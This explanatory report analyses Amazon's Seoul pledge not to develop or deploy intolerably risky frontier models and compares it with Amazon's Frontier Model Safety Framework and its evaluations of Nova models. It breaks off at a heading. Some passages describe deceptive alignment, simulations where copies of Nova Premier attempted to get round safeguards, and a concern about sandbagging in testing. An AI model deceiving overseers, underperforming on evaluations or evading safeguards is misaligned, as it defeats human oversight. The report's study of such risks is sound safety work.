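# Amazon's Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy AI models whose risks cannot be kept below intolerable levels

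## What did Amazon promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary commitments by companies that build the most capable AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting that followed the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. Amazon, which trains its own AI models as well as renting out computing power, was one of the sixteen companies that signed. The companies promise to look for severe dangers in their models. Their strongest promise, in Commitment IV, is not to "develop or deploy" a model at all in the extreme case where they cannot make it safe enough.

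The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the other signatories on the day, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They appear to be 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, based on the index of signatories in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

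Fortune (2024) pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific risk thresholds. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Each signatory did agree to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would handle severe risks, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework that month.

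Wilhelm (2025) observed in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* that discussion in Paris focused more on AI's benefits than its risks. This left the future of the Seoul commitments uncertain, though they still stood for all twenty signatories. The United States has since obtained a separate voluntary pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Amazon is not among the six signers Duball names in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (September 2026).

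When Amazon signed the commitments, David Zapolsky, its general counsel and senior vice president for global public policy, said the company was "proud to endorse" them. He described them as in many ways the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms. He added that companies should be open about how they manage the risks of frontier models and how they are "honoring their global commitments".

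In the press release, neither Zapolsky nor any other company representative mentioned stopping anything, but Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promise to "halt their models where they present extreme risks until they can make them safe". The trade press read the pledge the same way. AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* described a pledge to "kill development" of systems that cross a risk threshold, and ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that the firms would cease further development. That Amazon had promised to stop building such systems, and not merely to stop selling them, was therefore the ordinary understanding in the days after the summit, not one its critics invented later.

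### The terms of the pledge

The commitments cover only frontier AI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which reproduces the full text, defines this as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and a model well behind them falls outside the pledge, however many people use it.

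A threshold is a line that a company draws in advance, past which it counts a risk as intolerable unless the risk is reduced. Companies may define it by what a model can do, how likely harm is, what protections are in place or where the model will run, provided that someone can check whether the model has crossed it. Two examples from METR's collection show how widely thresholds can differ. OpenAI based one of its thresholds on whether a model is able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, even if it never shows that ability to a customer. xAI based one on what a model does when asked, and a model crosses it by answering at least 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions.

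Safeguards, which the Seoul text calls mitigations, are measures that reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide range of them, including removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring for users who show signs of malice. Security is also a safeguard, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the company's filters.

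Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose testers find that a model could guide a biology student through making a dangerous pathogen. The company trains the model to refuse, adds a filter and secures the weights. The model still has the ability, but fewer people can use it, and the residual risk is the chance that someone will. That chance is not negligible. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and that the success rate of such attacks has been falling but is still relatively high. They also find little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use a model, so any estimate of residual risk relies a good deal on judgement.

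### Commitment IV, sentence by sentence

Commitment IV depends on the two undertakings before it. Under Commitment II, the company sets its thresholds for intolerable risk, checks whether a model has crossed them and monitors how close it is getting. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and take input from "trusted actors", including, as appropriate, its home government (for Amazon, the US government). Under Commitment III, the company explains how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risk within those thresholds. If a company doesn't define its thresholds clearly under Commitment II, Commitment IV has very little effect, because nobody can tell when a model has crossed them.

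Commitment IV is three sentences long. In the first, signatories commit to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks meet or exceed the thresholds. Taken alone, this sentence only requires a company to write down a plan, and almost any explicit plan would satisfy it.

Under the next sentence, the plan must include processes to "further develop and deploy" models "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". A company may therefore continue with a model that has a dangerous ability if it judges that safeguards will keep the remaining risk below the thresholds. The condition covers development as well as deployment, so the company must forecast the risk before it trains such a model further, not just before launch.

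"In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. This is a direct promise about their conduct, whereas the earlier sentences concern processes.

Amazon's promise not to "develop or deploy" such a model seems to rule out both activities, just as a person who promises not to drink or smoke has promised to do neither. The words "at all" support this reading. So does the preceding sentence of the pledge, which puts development and deployment under one condition. If the last resort ruled out only deployment, the pledge would be milder in the extreme case than in the ordinary one.

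"Cannot" is harder to interpret, because it might mean that no adequate safeguard is possible or only that the company has not found one yet. Bengio assumes the second meaning when he uses "until" in his gloss. So did Microsoft, whose framework provided for a pause in development and deployment until safeguards had caught up with the risk. This looks like the only workable reading, because no company could show that a safeguard will never exist, and a promise that required such proof would never apply. The signatories' commitment, then, is closer to an open-ended pause than to a permanent ban.

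### How can a company not develop a model that already exists?

Companies usually discover a dangerous ability by testing a model, so the model already exists when they find it. If "develop" meant only "bring into existence", a company would often have broken its promise as soon as it applied. For the promise to work, there must be further development that the company can still stop after the test, and in practice there is quite a lot.

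The pledge "not to develop" a model can apply before training starts. Commitment I provides for risk assessment before and during training "as appropriate", and a company can judge a planned model partly from the one it has just built. METR's collection includes a rule of this kind from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. If a model required stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, Anthropic would not train further models of comparable or greater ability.

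A company can also stop partway through training, because developers save intermediate versions, or checkpoints, that they can test along the way. Anthropic planned to compare a model's abilities during training with those of the earlier model and to pause if the new model caught up before the security was ready. Meta ran its initial dangerous-ability tests on a first checkpoint. Amazon has likewise written that it evaluates its models during training as well as before deployment, so it should sometimes be able to discover a problem in time to halt training.

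Developers usually keep working on a model after its initial training, refining it for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains in ability come increasingly from this later work. The phrase "further develop", in the middle sentence of Commitment IV, is most useful for interpreting the pledge here. If a company may develop a model further only while residual risk stays below the thresholds, then the natural meaning of "not to develop" an existing model is to stop training and improving it. "At all" would extend that to a model the company has planned but not begun.

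Other signatories used similar terms in their own policies, at least in the versions that METR gathered in December 2025. OpenAI undertook to "halt further development" of a model at its highest danger level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Meta would "stop development". The Emirati company G42 would pause "further capabilities development" if it could not reach the necessary level of security. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is also development, so a company that halted all work on a dangerous model could never repair it. Under G42's wording, the company would stop making the model more capable but could still repair it. Meta similarly planned to keep looking for safeguards during its halt. The Seoul text does not rule out this approach or require a company to destroy a model, though Anthropic's policy did provide for deleting weights that the company could not adequately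 protect.

This matters even if the model never reaches the public, because a promise not to release it would not address two problems that METR describes. First, a model with dangerous abilities is a hazard to whoever holds it if security is too weak to prevent theft of the weights, and further training makes the model more valuable to steal. Second, METR argues that some problems can be found and fixed only during training. Its example is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while they are watching but pursues other aims when they are not.

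The Seoul text defines frontier AI, home governments and thresholds, but not "develop" or "deploy". A company whose own engineers used an unreleased model in their work would be deploying it in the ordinary sense of the word, but the text does not settle whether such use counts as deployment.

### What the company decides for itself

Amazon sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. It should consult others and explain its choices, but no outside body has to approve them. If a company sets its thresholds high enough, the pledge will never stop it from developing or deploying a model.

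Amazon also measures the risk itself. The condition in Commitment IV is that the companies "assess" the residual risk to be low enough. Under Commitment I they should consider the findings of outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and under Commitment VIII they explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". Commitment VII, on public transparency, exempts disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Outsiders may therefore never see the assessment behind a decision to continue, although companies should still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments.

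Finally, the companies kept a right to change their approaches to the commitments' stated outcomes. Because the science is still evolving, these approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case the companies will publish the change and their reasons. On a narrow reading, a company may revise its methods, say by adopting a better test or moving a threshold, while the promise not to develop remains unchanged. However, the clause refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise itself, in Commitment IV. A company could therefore argue that this last resort is only an approach, which it may replace with something else that still manages risk effectively. This broad reading is not absurd, but the narrow one fits better with the words "commit not to".

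In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that seven outside reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near a danger threshold. The reviewers were grading AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a group that has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The policies that METR collected are therefore good evidence of how signatories once understood the Seoul promise, but not of what those four companies would do today. On either reading of the clause, though, a signatory that gives up the promise to stop developing must say so publicly and explain why.

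## Does Amazon's framework make the same promise?

Amazon's framework does not make the same promise on paper. In the Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, Amazon promises five times not to deploy or release a dangerous model without safeguards, but it never promises to stop developing one. The document is eight pages long, and the last three describe the company's general security practices, so the relevant sentences are few enough to compare with Commitment IV one by one.

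### How a dangerous model reaches a launch decision

Amazon has set a Critical Capability Threshold in each of three fields: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Each threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs safeguards before release. Amazon checks whether a model has reached one by running a maximal capability evaluation, a test of the most the model can do in that field. It tests models during training and before launch, and has promised to retest released models before any major update that could make them meaningfully more capable.

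When a result exceeds a threshold, the testing team reports it to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the team that built the model. That team then adds safeguards. Some, such as refusal training and filters, should stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability after launch. Others should keep intruders away from the model's weights and the filters. Senior leadership reviews the plan for these safeguards, including how Amazon will measure whether they work, and must approve them before deployment.

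Amazon then runs a safeguards evaluation, testing the model again with the protections in place. Senior leadership reviews the report as part of a "go/no-go decision", though the framework does not specify who makes the final decision. If the safeguards fall short, Amazon delays the launch until it has found better ones. Amazon publishes information about the tests when it launches the model.

This is a sensible procedure for launching a product, but the framework has no equivalent for training. Leaders may learn halfway through a training run that a model has crossed a threshold, yet the framework's only go/no-go decision is about launch. Publication also depends on a launch, so if the decision is "no-go", Amazon has not promised to tell the public, and outsiders could not tell a safety hold from an ordinary delay.

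### The five sentences that hold a model back

The table gives the sentences in the order in which they appear, with the last resort of Commitment IV at the bottom.

| Place in the text | Trigger | What the company withholds | What ends the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, opening page | Model exceeds "specified risk thresholds" | Amazon "will not deploy" it | "appropriate safeguards in place" |
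| Framework, overview | Tests before deployment show that the model meets or exceeds a threshold | It "will not be publicly deployed" | "appropriate risk mitigation measures" |
| Framework, section 2 | Maximal capability evaluation shows that the model has hit a threshold | Amazon "will not deploy" it | Amazon has "implemented appropriate safeguards" |
| Framework, section 3 | New tests show that the safeguards do not work well enough | Amazon "will not deploy" it | Amazon has "identified and implemented appropriate additional safeguards" |
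| Framework, section 4 | None stated | Models "may not be publicly released" | "safeguards are applied" |
| Commitment IV | Safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | "not to develop or deploy" it "at all" | Company assesses that residual risks would stay below the thresholds |

The framework never says that Amazon would stop developing a model. It often uses the word "develop", but only to describe models that Amazon has developed or security during development. METR, which gave Amazon feedback on the framework, lists it among the policies with conditions for halting deployment but not among those with conditions for halting development. The omission runs across five sentences, so it seems unlikely to be a drafting slip. Amazon also describes its annual review as a way to uphold "our commitment to deploy safe and secure models", so the company seems to see its promise as being about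 deployment.

It is less clear whether "deploy" includes use inside the company, but reading it as public release only fits the document better. The overview summarises the same rule as section 2, and a single paragraph of section 4 uses deployment, launch and public release without distinguishing them. Two of the five sentences concern public release only, however, and the other three could be read as covering internal use too, since "publicly" would otherwise be redundant. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, also seems to distinguish deployment from internal use, referring to a decision to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The Seoul text does not define "deploy" either, but this matters less there because the promise also covers development.

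The change from "at all" to "until" weakens the promise less than it seems to, because Commitment IV is itself best read as an open-ended pause. If Amazon never finds adequate safeguards, it never releases the model, which on this point is what it promised in Seoul. Amazon's wording does imply that the model will launch one day, which Commitment IV does not. But "at all" mattered mainly because it ruled out every kind of work on the model, and "until" doesn't affect which kinds are ruled out.

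The word "appropriate" is a bigger problem. The Seoul test is whether residual risk stays below a limit set in advance. Amazon's thresholds describe abilities, which a model still has after safeguards are added. Amazon therefore needs another standard for judging whether the safeguards are good enough. Its standard is that they be "appropriate", and it gives one example, "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors".

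That example shows that the safeguards have failed if attackers can get instructions for a weapon whenever they like. But Amazon gives no figure for how often attackers must succeed, so it is unclear whether one success in fifty attempts would also count as failure. With a weapon, a single success may be enough. On a more generous reading, Amazon tests the protected model against the original threshold and passes it only if users can no longer get that level of help. This would be close to the Seoul test. Section 3 allows this reading, because its hold applies to a model that still "meets or exceeds" a threshold when Amazon tests it with safeguards in place. Amazon could have settled the matter by defining the level of risk it would accept.

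The release rule in section 4 is the loosest of the five. Its literal wording would allow release with any safeguard, even one that didn't work. Leadership must also approve the safeguards, so judging the rule by that sentence alone would be unfair, but the sentence adds nothing to the other four rules.

### A model that fails during training

Suppose Amazon is halfway through training a large model. A test of an intermediate version shows that the model can guide someone with no expertise through making and using a biological weapon, which puts it over the weapons threshold. Engineers add filters and train the model to refuse such requests. Specialists Amazon hired to attack the model still get complete instructions whenever they try.

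On release the two texts agree. Amazon may not launch the model, and it must keep looking for safeguards if it ever wants to.

Suppose that Amazon's programmers want to use the unfinished model to write code. A promise not to develop or deploy the model "at all" leaves little room for this. The framework, on its likelier reading, does not forbid it. Amazon does restrict who can operate a model. Engineers and data scientists must belong to approved permission groups and log in with hardware security tokens. But these rules don't address whether anyone should use the model.

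Commitment IV and the framework differ most on the second half of the training run. Under Commitment IV, Amazon would stop making the model more capable but could keep trying to make it safe. Under the framework, it could finish the run as planned and start on a larger successor while the safety team was still looking for a filter that worked.

Amazon would have to protect the weights in the meantime, because its duty to apply security measures begins when it determines that a model has reached a threshold, even if the model is still in development. But those measures might fail, and Amazon's stated response would still be not to deploy the model, which does not prevent theft of the weights.

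If the security holds, keeping a model in a data centre and away from the public removes most of the danger that it will help someone build a weapon. The missing word therefore matters less than it first appears to.

### Why a hold on release does least for automated AI research

The same reply does not work for Amazon's third threshold. A model reaches this threshold when it can replace human researchers and fully automate building and deploying frontier models that pose severe risks. Harm from weapons and cyberattacks depends on a malicious person getting hold of the model. But the user best placed to cause harm through automated AI research is the developer itself, even if it never sells the model to anyone, because it already has the computing power, data and training software.

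Amazon could hold such a model back from every customer and still run many copies of it to design the next one. The successor might have the weapons skills that the first model lacked. Amazon says it set the threshold because automated research could speed up the development of models that pose greater chemical, biological or cyber risks. That acceleration could happen before senior leadership met to decide on a launch.

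The safeguards are also poorly suited to internal use. Refusals and filters are meant to hinder malicious users, but Amazon's own researchers would have legitimate reasons to automate their work with the model. Internal use might well be safer than public use, since staff would be watching and fewer people would be involved, and Amazon points out that automated research could help solve global problems. Such arguments could justify going ahead under strict conditions. The framework sets no such conditions, whereas Commitment IV would require Amazon to judge the residual risk acceptable before developing the model further.

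### The best case for Amazon

Amazon opens the framework by calling it consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments and linking to their text. It does not present the framework as a replacement for those commitments, and the framework does not include the public notice that the Seoul text requires when a signatory changes its approach. Amazon can fairly argue that its promise not to develop models whose risks cannot be kept below intolerable levels still stands, and that a document about how it tests and launches models did not need to repeat it.

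Amazon's practices during development also help support the pledge. Testing starts during training, and the testing team reports any result over a threshold, so senior leaders should often find out in time to stop. Amazon reviews training data at various stages to remove material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. It encrypts intermediate versions of its models and trains them on isolated networks. It also says it will use the framework "to guide our model development and launch decisions", which might include a decision to halt.

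These points narrow the gap between the framework and the Seoul promise but don't close it. If the promise still stands, Amazon has not withdrawn the last resort in Commitment IV, and leaving development out of the framework does not by itself break the promise to stop. But Commitment IV also calls for written processes for both further development and deployment, and Amazon has written them only for deployment. The word "guide" does not supply a process for development, because leaders could read the framework, take it seriously, continue training and still fully comply with it.

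Weight security is the strongest practical argument because it addresses theft directly, but it cannot help with risky internal use or with flaws that developers can fix only in training. It also doesn't help once Amazon gives the weights away. Amazon (2026) announced on 1 December that its new frontier model, Ergo, has open weights, so customers can run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. This does not breach the framework if Ergo is below every threshold. But the tests before release have to be right, because Amazon cannot recall a model that other people have copied, or make them keep a filter that it adds later.

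### Which models the framework covers

The framework applies only to frontier models that Amazon develops. Amazon's cloud business also offers other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, which customers can now run inside their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). The framework's tests and holds don't apply to Claude, but Commitment IV refers to "a model or system" without specifying whose, and a company that rents out a model is arguably deploying it. The omission may not matter much for Claude, because Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments itself and has its own safety policy. It would matter more for a model from a developer that never signed.

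In another respect, the framework may be broader than the pledge. The Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while Amazon applies "frontier" to its own models more freely. For example, Amazon calls Ergo a frontier model, but reports that it scored 65.4 on software tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A model that far behind might fall outside the Seoul definition, but Amazon could hardly deny that its framework applies to a model it calls frontier.

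### Later statements and the annual review

Amazon has since restated its promise in much the same terms. The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, has a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 31 October, Amazon writes that it will apply appropriate safeguards "before deploying any model that reaches these thresholds". Asked how it tests whether a model is fit for "moving beyond the development stage", Amazon listed testing methods but mentioned no result that would make it stop development. Elsewhere it describes its strategy as "grounded in pre-deployment evaluation and post-deployment monitoring".

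Those answers concern only Nova, Amazon's main family of models at the time. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that the company was retiring most of the family to concentrate on a single frontier model. The framework is not specific to Nova, so the change of models does not alter the promise.

Amazon also promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it "as necessary", so the first review was due by February 2026. No revised version seems to have appeared. Amazon still linked to the original file in a copy of its OECD report dated 4 November 2025, and METR quoted the original wording that December, but both predate that deadline. Amazon may have carried out the review and decided that nothing needed to change. Its promise allows for that and does not require it to announce the outcome.

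## What would trigger the promise, and has any Amazon model come close?

Amazon's published evaluations of Nova 2 Lite (January 2026) and Nova Premier (July 2025) reported that neither model crossed a Critical Capability Threshold. Both came closest on weapons. Outside testers found that Nova 2 Lite gave people meaningful help in planning radiological attacks, and that Premier routinely showed one of the abilities a model would need to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

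### The three thresholds

A model crosses Amazon's weapons threshold if it can give "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It must meet every part of this test, so a model that can explain how to grow a pathogen but not how to spread it is below the threshold. On the wording, a model that helps a trained microbiologist finish a weapon but leaves a novice stuck is also below it. Amazon doesn't say how often the novice must succeed for the help to count as reliable.

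To cross the cyber threshold, a model must enable a "moderately skilled" person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate developing and exploiting them. Speeding up attacks on flaws that are already public isn't enough. This threshold omits the word "reliably", so in principle a few successes might meet it.

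The third threshold requires the model to replace human researchers rather than help anyone, "fully automating" all the work of creating and releasing severely dangerous frontier models. This is a very high bar. A model that could write all the code, run every experiment and interpret most of the results would still be below the threshold if it needed a few people to choose which ideas to pursue. Yet a company with such a model might make several years' progress in one. The acceleration that worries Amazon would begin long before a model reached the threshold.

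Testers also have to forecast whether the resulting models "will pose severe risk". On a literal reading, a system that fully automated the development of harmless models wouldn't meet the threshold, though it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it would build only harmless ones.

### Uplift compared with what?

For weapons and cyberattacks, the model must provide "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Amazon gives no figure for "material", and the only tool it names in the definitions is internet search. Amazon does not specify whether other companies' models count as tools.

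The choice of baseline could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose 5% of novices can complete some step towards a weapon with internet search, 30% can do it with a rival's chatbot, and 32% can do it with Amazon's model. Amazon's model then provides a great deal of uplift over search but almost none over the rival. If the rival's next model raises its figure to 60%, Amazon could release a model nearly twice as helpful as its last one and still report no uplift over the rival.

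The wording suggests that rivals' models count, because a chatbot is a publicly available tool in the ordinary sense. But a public model may have abilities that the public can't use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI treats GPT-5 as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. If OpenAI's safeguards work, the public can't get GPT-5's most dangerous help, so the model shouldn't raise the baseline much. The case for counting open-weight models is stronger, since people can run them without the developer's filters. By that logic, Amazon's own Ergo is now part of the baseline for Amazon's future models.

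A reasonable argument for a moving baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm if it adds nothing to what anyone can already get. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others' models, so all their models could become steadily more dangerous without any of them crossing a threshold. That fits poorly with the Seoul idea of a risk that is intolerable in itself. The automated research threshold avoids this problem because it has no such baseline.

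### How Amazon looks for a crossing

A maximal capability evaluation has to test a model beyond ordinary use, because a determined attacker will try harder than most customers. Amazon accepts that one test will rarely be enough, so it combines three methods.

Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. They are easy to repeat and allow direct comparisons between models, but a high score on a biology exam does not show that a model can help someone build a working weapon. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and assess its responses. Uplift studies match the wording of the thresholds most closely. In a controlled trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift.

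To find a model's limits, testers would ideally switch off its filters and use a version that doesn't refuse. They could then put the safeguards back and test those separately, which is what Amazon's safeguards evaluation is for. Amazon's published results mix the two kinds of test, so several are hard to interpret.

### Results on weapons

The newer results come from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), in which Krishna, Memelli and colleagues on Amazon's responsible AI team compared Nova 2 Lite with Premier and the older Nova Pro. Their benchmarks covered hazardous knowledge (WMDP), finding errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench) and solving practical problems in virology (the Virology Capabilities Test). The table also includes Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. All figures are percentages. For Nova 2 Lite, the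 biology and chemistry figures are the best from its three reasoning settings.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-Bench | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench, unguided | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, guided | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The virology scores deserve more attention than Amazon gives them. Expert virologists average 22.1% on that test even with internet access, so both newer models beat the experts. This suggests that the "expert-level" part of the definition is no longer far off, at least for some kinds of laboratory advice. The scores don't put either model over the threshold, though, because answering questions about a virology experiment is much easier than guiding a novice through making and using a weapon.

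Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, ran an uplift study of Nova 2 Lite with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the overall weapons threshold. However, the study found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological field, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of people's attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics.

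Krishna and colleagues don't say how large this uplift was. They also don't describe the participants' expertise or what the comparison group could use, so the study doesn't show which baseline Amazon applies. They describe the chemical, biological and nuclear results as below the risk threshold, but don't say this separately about the radiological result. An "overall" verdict on the field is not quite what's needed, because a single type of weapon is enough to cross the threshold. The most likely explanation, which Amazon could have stated, is that better plans still fell well short of reliably producing and deploying a device, in which case the threshold was not crossed.

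They also write that the results in the other three fields confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems". This suggests that safeguards were on during the study. If so, the study measured what people could get from the model with safeguards, which may be less than the model can do without them.

Nemesys's earlier work on Premier was smaller and was not a controlled trial. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the firm gave the model 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer blind, from 0 to 10, for accuracy, completeness and safety. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 (61%) of the prompts that experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer.

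The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely displayed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological threats. Amazon called the analysis limited and exploratory, and promised more rigorous studies for later models. The 800-person study was a real improvement in scale. Still, Amazon released Premier as safe with little direct evidence about uplift, because its human evaluation of the model covered only biology and had no comparison group.

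### Results on cyberattacks

Nova 2 Lite did better at hacking than its predecessors, which had done poorly. Without guidance, it solved four of the 40 Cybench challenges, while Pro and Premier had each solved one. Most of its gains were on easy challenges. It could often spot a weakness in a program without turning it into a working attack, and Amazon's testers sometimes had to lead it through the steps.

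Expert testers then connected the model to Hack The Box, a service that provides realistic networks for practising attacks. They let it work alone, gave it extra context where it failed, and finally had people work alongside it. Krishna and colleagues report that the model brought only a marginal improvement in cloud security tasks, "within 10% of human baseline", and did not cross the threshold. They don't publish scores for the other parts of this exercise.

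Amazon's internal security teams tried to use Premier to build malware that could evade detection and to find unknown flaws in older versions of open-source software. These tasks match the threshold better than Cybench does, because the threshold concerns discovering new vulnerabilities and Cybench's challenges have known answers. But Amazon published no success rate for these tasks. It concluded that Premier had "capable guardrails", and said that the model refused or filters intervened when a conversation turned to advanced techniques.

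That finding is about safeguards. In one Cybench challenge, a content filter stopped Premier before it could finish an attack it had correctly outlined, and Amazon counted this as a sign that the model had limited ability to exploit the flaw. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Premier failed many other challenges for reasons that seem unrelated to the filter, so it was probably below the threshold anyway, but the test doesn't show the most it can do. Amazon names an outside reviewer for each of the other two fields, but none for the cyber results on either model.

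### Results on automated AI research

The evidence that Nova models were below the threshold is strongest here. Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks in which a model must edit code, run experiments and improve a result within a fixed computing budget. In one task, Nova 2 Lite had to repair a damaged language model using a smaller, intact one. It copied the missing part without checking that the sizes matched, and the repair failed. In another, it kept redesigning a model and overlooked the need to train it.

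METR reviewed the transcripts and standard benchmark scores and agreed that Nova 2 Lite was below the threshold. It relied mainly on results that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, in which tests show much less than a model can do, and to put an upper bound on how long the model could have been in internal use before its release.

METR rescored Premier's work on six tasks by hand. Each solution either didn't function or was materially worse than the reference solution. METR judged that better prompting or modest further training would be unlikely to change its conclusion. That judgement is easy to accept because the threshold, full automation, is so high.

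Krishna and colleagues also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of Premier worked together or competed under pressure to misbehave. Other AI models checked the results for unsafe tool use or attempts to get round safeguards, and flagged such behaviour in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon attributes the higher rate to Premier's greater ability to handle complex interactions, and found on review that nothing crossed a threshold. METR saw no sabotage or strategic deception in the logs it examined. However, it noticed that filters had been active, and recommended repeating some tests without them to rule out "sandbagging" (performing below the model's true ability).

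### The missing number

Amazon has not published any test score that would count as crossing a threshold. Nova 2 Lite got 29% on the virology test, but readers can't tell what score, if any, would worry Amazon. The same is true of Cybench, RE-Bench and the uplift studies. In the Premier evaluation, Amazon says it shares prompts and answers with outside assessors to get their final view on the thresholds. Expert judgement is a sensible way to combine several imperfect tests, but a company that doesn't say beforehand what results would change its mind can always find the latest one acceptable.

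The choice of comparison models makes this worse. Amazon compares its scores with those of earlier Nova models, which shows progress within the company. It doesn't test rivals' models alongside its own, but would need to if the uplift baseline includes them.

### Ergo and the models in between

Nova 2 Lite is one of four models in the Nova 2 family, according to Amazon's technical report. Amazon promised to publish safety reports on other Nova models as they became generally available, but it appears to have published none. Constantin reported that Premier is among the models Amazon has been retiring.

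The evaluations therefore provide little information about Ergo, which Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) describes as a coding model that is free to download. The framework requires tests of Ergo itself, and the Nova results can't replace them. Tests with filters on would also be of little use, because Ergo's weights are open and users can run it without the filters.

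Amazon's own comparisons provide some indirect evidence that Ergo is unlikely to replace a whole research staff. It scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark, against 57.5 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On Amazon's internal test of very long software tasks, it scored 20.5, against 72.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The cyber threshold deserves the most attention because Ergo is built for software engineering and outperformed the previous generation of closed models on Amazon's held-out coding tasks. But coding scores alone don't show whether it helps a moderately skilled attacker find new vulnerabilities.

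### Why these releases don't test the promise to halt

Amazon released Nova 2 Lite and Premier because it judged them to be below the thresholds. The promise to hold back a model applies only if the model crosses a threshold and the safeguards prove inadequate, and Amazon reported neither event. The releases are evidence that Amazon runs tests and lets outsiders see some of the results, but not that it would give up a launch, let alone stop a training run, after spending heavily on a model.

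The radiological finding is the closest the promise has come to being tested, but Amazon did not have to decide whether to stop. After the unwelcome result, it added safeguards and went ahead, which the framework would allow even if a model had crossed a threshold, as long as the safeguards worked. Neither evaluation mentions a model that Amazon withheld, though there might be no public record of one, because Amazon ties publication to launches.

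## How have outside assessors judged the promise, and can anyone enforce it?

Outside assessors have rated Amazon's framework as about average for the industry and weak on the promise not to develop or deploy models that are too risky. No regulator can clearly enforce the Seoul promise. California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published framework, but Amazon's contains no promise to stop developing a model. The European rules come closer to enforcing the pledge because they cover development, though they may not apply to a model that Amazon never releases.

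### The Seoul Tracker

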